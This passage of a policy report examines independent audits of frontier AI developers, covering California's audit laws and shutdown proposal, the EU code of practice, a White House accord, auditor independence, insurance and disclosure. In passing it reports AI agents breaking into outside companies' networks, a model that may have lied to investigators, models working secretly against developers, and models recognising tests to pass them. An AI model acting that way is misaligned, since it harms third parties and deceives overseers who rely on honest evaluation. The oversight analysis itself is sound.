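Process audits still have two advantages. They can remain relevant as developers release new models every few months, while a certificate for a single model would soon be out of date. They can also identify bad processes that cause accidents. If Bonta's account of the Hugging Face attack is right, OpenAI used a flawed test environment and did not monitor it properly, and a good process audit might have revealed either fault.

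Companies that have already paid for an ISO audit may be able to reuse it in California. SB 813 directs the state to accept earlier work where it meets the new requirements, to avoid duplication. Mondaq gives ISO/IEC 42001 as one example, but says that someone would first have to check for gaps between its requirements and SB 813's. Whether an IVO's approval means more than a management certificate will depend partly on how strictly the agency judges those gaps.

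### External evaluators in Europe

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, covers tests of AI models. Signing it is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, a developer must generally have both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators test a model. The developer reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI.

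The code lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but a developer may also fail to appoint one because it offers too little money, time or access.

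The developer normally chooses and pays these evaluators. The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, a check the developer does not control. The Next Web reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, which probably gives the Commission more people to call on. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

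The Act sets mandatory minimum requirements, so a developer that sells its models in Europe can face this fine even if it never signed the code.

### California's November report

Nine days after signing the two audit laws, Newsom issued an order to speed them up. The order followed the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone.

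| | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for approving IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Register of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |

Mondaq gives both May and December 2027 as the date for the register. December is more likely, because it appears in Mondaq's closing list of deadlines and in Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, which gives May as the date for the IVO criteria. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in January 2029.

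The order also called for state agencies to consider placing IVOs inside the largest developers and having outsiders verify the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. The Government Operations Agency responded in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Four experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper that treated the AI race as a collective action problem.

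The report's proposals would reverse the main choice in SB 53. The state, rather than developers, would set baseline safety standards, and independent testing would be compulsory throughout a model's training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). IVOs would need a licence. They would turn the state's standards into tests, have enough access to the models to run them, and send regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

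The report recommends only that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies would no longer pick their own. A METR staff member had told state senators in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would apparently still pay for the evaluations, since the report also suggests a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund a public computing service.

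Several other proposals would make problems easier to discover. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and more kinds of incident would count as critical. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

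State officials could also order a developer to shut down a model if they had strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the mildest measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. California could then stop a company's product before anyone had proved that it broke a rule, a power that no food certifier in this history had. This proposal is likely to be the most contested, because a mistaken order could interrupt a service that many businesses depend on.

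None of this is law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, but these would go to Newsom's successor as governor, Xavier Becerra, for signature. He promised to work quickly for "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", a phrase that does not mention compulsory audits. Anthropic's head of global affairs, Tino Cuéllar, who helped write *Trust but Verify* before he joined the company, welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. California has already dropped compulsory audits twice, once by veto and once by amendment, though both times this was before AI agents had attacked outside companies.

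### The White House accord

The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on what the White House now calls "super intelligence". Each company promised four layers of control:

- controls that monitor its models during training and use
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
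- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, penalty or government certificate, and it puts no agency in charge, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. It also doesn't say what the auditor must test or who is qualified to do it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the companies being audited set their own standards. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar weakness because no regulator could punish companies that fell short.

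According to the National Law Review, the accord is notable mainly because leading AI companies endorsed a principle familiar from banking, that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A new federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027, based on the 120 days mentioned in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

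The external auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". Like an ISO audit, this measures the company against its own intentions. The findings go to the board, which has a legal duty to look after the company and its shareholders. Directors might well act on a report that the company's agents could break into a third party's network, since the company could be sued. They have less reason to act on a danger that is mainly to people outside the company and would be hard to trace back to it.

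On 3 December members of the task force met the companies, with SpaceX now listed in xAI's place, and announced a timetable. Reuters reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

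Deadlines make the promise easier to check, because outsiders can ask in January whether each company has named an auditor. But the deadline for naming auditors comes a month before the deadline for minimum standards, and four months before the deadline for California's criteria on auditor qualifications. The first auditors will therefore have to start with whatever rules their clients already have.

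## Ways to keep AI auditors strict

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and said it was keeping its promises under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that the agreements offered less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged to evaluators in September. No law required OpenAI to offer anything, and several proposals would make auditors less dependent on what a developer chooses to give them.

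### What AI auditors depend on

The "soft pressure" that the METR staff member described to California senators is common. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assemblymember who worked on both of California's audit laws, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

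METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' models, and that it controls its own research methods. It also admits that free computing power and access to unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. It recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

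Money is probably not METR's main weakness. Donors promised it about $71 million in roughly six months of 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It could therefore have paid for the roughly $400,000 in computing credit that OpenAI gave it for the Hugging Face inquiry, but only OpenAI could provide its agents' internal records. The inquiry took six days instead of the planned two, and METR relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 70,000 messages. According to The Next Web, the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them. METR could have partially checked the results by having another company's model read the same messages.

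Developers also control the timetable. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

Anthropic directly pays the consulting firm Accenture for the evaluators Accenture is placing inside Anthropic. Under a separate business relationship, Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, so a harsh report could hurt Accenture's own sales.

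Evaluators also need employees at AI companies to talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

### Why a good reputation may not be enough

Accounting firms also take money from the companies they audit. Legal scholars call them gatekeepers because they can disrupt misconduct by withholding approval. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews the theory that a gatekeeper with many clients stays honest because its reputation is worth more than one client's favour. For example, an auditor that makes a yearly profit of $50,000 from each of 200 clients would be foolish to risk $10 million a year to please one of them.

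Langenbucher also gives critics' reasons for doubting this theory, and several apply to AI auditors. Outsiders often can't tell when an auditor has failed. One client may pay so much that losing it would hurt the auditor more than a damaged reputation, or the auditor may have other business with the client, as Accenture does with Anthropic. Individual employees may gain from pleasing a client even when their firm does not. Reputation may also matter less during a boom.

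The usual cautionary example is the credit rating industry before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that sold bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could have the same problem.

Some scholars would make gatekeepers pay for the harm they fail to prevent, even if they were not careless. Langenbucher thinks this would work badly for AI, because financial auditors work with settled rules and the rules for AI are still changing. A small nonprofit facing that liability would probably stop doing audits. She prefers accreditation and independence requirements like those for the EU's notified bodies, the certifiers that member states authorise to assess products. She also wants each audited company to have a body, similar to a board's audit committee, that can explain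 technical findings to managers and lawyers.

### Licensed regulators that compete

*Regulatory Markets*, by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a system in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete by finding better or cheaper methods. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters argue that specialist firms understand AI better than officials do and can update their methods faster.

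The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, follows a similar plan. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations, which would report to federal overseers. A developer could not use an unlicensed auditor or leave the scheme the way a farm can leave a voluntary label.

Even if the government licenses auditors, an AI company could still look for the most lenient one. The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* compares private AI regulators to credit rating agencies and asks whether they risk "another 2008". Defenders can answer that the government would withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients missed the required outcomes. That threat should work for common failures, such as a model that often helps people write malicious software.

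When disasters are rare, the government would usually learn too late that a regulator was lenient. Suppose the developers under a strict regulator have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a lenient one have a 1% chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record, but the lenient one still has a 90% chance. Officials who judged the regulators only by results would probably see no difference, so they would need to repeat some of the regulators' tests themselves.

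### Letting someone else choose and pay the auditor

Under current plans for private verification, AI developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers, which AI Frontiers considers a key design flaw. A public body could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a central fund, as researchers did for pollution auditors in Gujarat.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could help start. Siegel-Singh also favours pooled payment. Anthropic says it wants "pooled or government sources" to pay for evaluation in the long term, although it currently pays Accenture itself.

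A pooled fund protects an auditor better against one angry developer than against all of them at once. If five developers each voluntarily gave $20 million a year, a report that embarrassed one of them would put a fifth of the fund at risk. A new test that most of their models failed could threaten all $100 million. A compulsory levy would avoid this problem, as long as the developers' forum did not decide how to spend the money.

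Auditors paid by the government face a different risk, political pressure. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is an independent division of the US Commerce Department, but in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A president could use such a channel to protect a favoured company or hurry a model through its tests.

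Assigning auditors at random under fixed rules would leave officials less room for favouritism. The European Union also spreads power among the 60 experts on its scientific panel, with no more than three from any one country. If the panel issues a warning about a model, the European Commission gains the power to investigate. A third of the members can jointly ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

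METR's experience suggests that changing who pays would not be enough. It takes no fees but still has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because they decide whether it gets access. An assigned auditor would need a legal right to see the model and the relevant records, and enough time to study them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and say how extensive they must be.

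### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

A company can call itself audited whether the auditor spent months with its internal records or four days with a finished model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference visible:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | When it could be used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | now, as a starting point for all frontier AI |
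| 2 | risks across the company, with more access and less reliance on its statements | soon, for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | more again, taking fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | not yet feasible |
| 4 | that the company has not deceived the auditor in any important way | not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues also want standard contract terms, so that a developer can't choose whichever auditor accepts the weakest terms. People who move between an AI company and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. Auditors would state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and each audit would expire when those conditions changed, for example when the developer updated a model's safeguards.

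A separate non-profit body would then watch the auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects firms that audit American listed companies. The government would have to approve the body's final standards and could take away an auditor's accreditation. The Department of Agriculture plays this role for organic certifiers.

Buyers may ignore the level of an audit and notice only that a company has passed, as egg buyers noticed "free-range" and not the stocking density. Brundage and colleagues propose writing audit requirements into government purchasing rules, with stricter ones for uses such as defence and health. This would partly solve the problem, because an official required to buy a Level 2 product would have to check the level.

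Many of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits. These contributors are also the people who know what developers currently refuse to show evaluators.

### When a fine costs less than a delay

A strict audit changes little if a developer can ignore it cheaply. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $65 billion in annualised revenue takes in about every eight minutes.

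Total revenue overstates what a company loses by delaying one model, because the company can keep selling its other models. Some customers will wait for the new model, so their payments will be late but not lost. The company would also have spent part of the extra revenue on computing power.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the new model would permanently win enough business in each early week to add $100 million in revenue, and that serving those customers would cost $40 million. A four-week delay then costs $240 million in lost profit, although total revenue over the four weeks is $5 billion. In the compliance condition, *c* is $240 million. If the company risks nothing except the fine, the condition becomes *qF* ≥ *c*:

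| Total fine, *F* | Chance of detection needed, *q* |
|---|---|
| $1 million, for one violation of SB 53 | no chance is high enough |
| $100 million, for 100 such violations | no chance is high enough |
| $480 million | 50% |
| $1.95 billion, or 3% of yearly revenue | 12% |

The last row uses the percentage in the EU's AI Act. With a $1 million fine and a 50% chance of detection, the company would comply only if it also stood to lose $479 million in future profit, for example because business customers would leave.

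A close race raises the cost of waiting. If a rival could use the four weeks to take customers worth another $260 million in profit, *c* would rise to $500 million, and even the EU's maximum fine would need a 26% chance of detection to deter a violation.

Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine on a first offence, and courts may reduce a very large one. The law could instead forbid a release until an auditor had approved it, so that skipping the audit would save no time. But each week of auditing would then cost the client $60 million in the first example. A developer with that much at stake would press hard for a quick approval, so auditors who could stop a release would most need protection from their clients.

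### Making insurers pay for mistakes

An AI Frontiers proposal would require developers to carry liability insurance instead of hiring their own verifiers. An insurer that misjudges a developer must pay the resulting claims, so it has a reason to send strict inspectors. It can charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Fire insurers once gave Underwriters Laboratories a similar reason to test products properly.

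Insurers can also have reason to pay for precautions that a single company would neglect. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which protects the neighbours too. Its owner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' safety, but an insurer that covers the whole street has reason to do so. An insurer of several AI developers might likewise pay for safety research that all of them could use.

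Insurance is best at encouraging precautions that cost less than they save in premiums. Suppose a developer has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $10 billion in insured harm. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, the annual premium is $50 million. Security that halved the chance would save $25 million a year, so the developer would pay $15 million for it. It would not accept a delay that cost $240 million for the same reduction in one year's risk. The insured harm would have to be $96 billion for the premium savings to cover that delay.

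Few private insurers would cover a loss that large. Trout (2024) therefore proposes a mandatory government disaster insurance programme for every developer above a certain level of computing power. Developers would pay a fee for each training run based on its risk, which independent experts would help estimate. Trout now works for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

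Regulators could also make catastrophe bonds a condition of a developer's licence, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. Investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. A separate company holds the investors' money, so the money would still be available if the disaster bankrupted the developer.

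These arrangements all need someone who can estimate the risk, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* casts doubt on whether insurers can. Insurers don't know which AI models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that several large insurers, including AIG, have asked regulators to let them limit coverage for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

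These problems mostly concern businesses that use AI. A law could make a handful of developers open their records to insurers as a condition of cover. The insurers would still have to hire AI auditors, but those auditors would work for a company that loses money if they are lenient. However, a lenient insurer might collect premiums for many years before a disaster exposed its mistake.

Developers could also insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a system in which each company would pay part of the cost of a competitor's catastrophe, as many large American law firms do through mutual insurers. The companies would then have a financial reason to watch one another, as the large kosher agencies do. But sharing costs can weaken each company's own reason to be careful. If five developers split every loss equally, one that prevented a $100 million loss would save only $20 million.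 Each would have to bear a larger share of its own losses to keep a strong reason to prevent them.

### Trading legal protection for audits

Other proposals use legal protection to reward developers that accept oversight. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued for a version called private governance. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, turned it into a model law. SB 813 originally offered similar protection from lawsuits, but almost none remained in the end. In 2026, Connecticut opted for a pilot programme of up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without protecting it completely.

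Protection from lawsuits can attract developers that would otherwise avoid an audit, but it conflicts with the insurance proposal. A protected developer needs little liability insurance, and its insurer has little reason to inspect it. American law already makes developers hard to sue, partly because AI is a new field with few well-established precautions. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an injured person generally has to prove that the developer failed to take such a precaution and that it would have prevented the harm.

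Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by limiting the damages audited companies owe, rather than eliminating them, and by denying this protection to any company that hid information from its auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection mainly for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow good practice. This would stop developers from silencing them with the threat of a lawsuit, while leaving developers liable for harm.

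### Publishing what auditors find

A developer that can keep a bad report private may fix the fault or hire a different auditor. Publishing the report makes switching auditors less useful. It also lets other evaluators judge whether the work was thorough, which is why Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI gives it some freedom to report what it finds. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions.

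Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This could keep an important warning out of the report. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

Publishing a full audit report would sometimes be dangerous, because describing a weakness may help criminals exploit it. It could also make employees less frank with auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary and sending the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

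Langenbucher recommends a short certificate or score for each client and fuller disclosure of the auditors' methods and standards. Scores alone could become as uninformative as food safety grades if almost every developer got a high one. Regulators could also publish each auditor's record, including how often a second test found a fault the first missed. Since the 2008 crisis, American law has required credit rating agencies to disclose statistics on the performance of their ratings.

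More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking developers to let evaluators keep full editorial control. They also suggested giving several evaluation groups the same access as a developer's own safety staff. A lenient report would then be riskier, because another group might publish a stricter one about the same model.

### Making a framework harder to weaken

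Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its safety framework, but it can avoid the fine by rewriting the framework first. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can see the change, but the developer loses very little by making it.

A waiting period would give developers less reason to loosen their own safety frameworks to avoid complying with them. Suppose a framework requires a safeguard that takes four weeks to install, and the law says that any looser rule takes effect only 90 days after publication. The developer could then release its next model sooner by installing the safeguard than by waiting for the looser rule. Lawmakers could also apply the old rule to every model already in training. Stricter rules could take effect immediately.

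Developers might respond by putting less in their frameworks from the start, as Anthropic seems to have done in California. A legal minimum for the contents of a framework would limit how much they could leave out.

A waiting period could also force a developer to keep using a useless test, so an outside body could approve urgent corrections. That body would still have to decide whether a new test was looser than the old one, which is harder with AI tests than with limits on hens per hectare. One solution is to run both tests on the same model and publish both results. If the model fails the old test but passes the new one, the developer has to explain why.

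### When the developer writes the standard

An audit against a developer's own promises can be useful if those promises could prove false. Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for secretly working against their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence could contradict any of these. A promise that a manager will review the test results is much easier to keep, even if the model is dangerous.

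Auditors should also be free to judge a developer by more than its own promises. Brundage and colleagues want them to compare a company's practices with the law and the industry's best practice, and to choose their own criteria where necessary. An auditor could then report that a developer had followed its own rule but that the rule was weaker than its competitors'. Customers and regulators would know this, though somebody would still have to act on it.

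A public standard would give the auditor a firmer basis for criticism. An earlier version of SB 813, which the California Assembly analysed, would have had a state commission write two standards, one for meeting legal requirements and a more advanced one for systems that substantially exceeded them. A developer could not have passed by lowering its own promises, and the advanced standard would have let careful developers earn recognition for doing more.

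BSA, a software industry group, objects that setting up such a system before the methods have matured could favour particular tests. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only because the law requires it. Auditors may then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan is more worried that without strong requirements, companies will stage tests to reassure the public. Her concern seems more pressing while developers can choose the standard, the auditor and the time allowed. Even if a few companies did only the minimum, a requirement would still bind those that would otherwise do less.

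### Whether there are enough auditors

Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time employees.

That might almost be enough for a few developers. Suppose six companies each release six major models a year, and each audit takes eight people 20 working days. The 36 audits would need 5,760 days of work, or about 26 people working 220 days a year. If each model needed four separate teams, covering for example hacking, biology, loss of control and information security, the total would be about 105 people. Continuous monitoring and independent re-checks would add to this, and random assignment would require several qualified teams in every subject.

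Auditors also need rare skills. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, says that evaluators with enough expertise will probably have met AI company staff already. Long waiting periods between jobs at AI companies and jobs at auditors would make auditors more independent but leave fewer of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work in groups or hire subcontractors to cover all the necessary subjects. But after the Jensen Farms outbreak, the auditing company and its subcontractor blamed each other, so a joint AI audit would need one organisation to take responsibility for the result.

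The supply of AI auditing is growing. Vals AI, a company that tests how well models perform professional tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Rapid growth is risky because a new auditor has no reputation and may attract clients by being lenient, as new garages did in New York's emissions tests. An oversight body could re-check new auditors more often.

More people will not solve every problem with the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to know whether results apply outside the specific settings tested. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass. Mallen nevertheless sees fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it.
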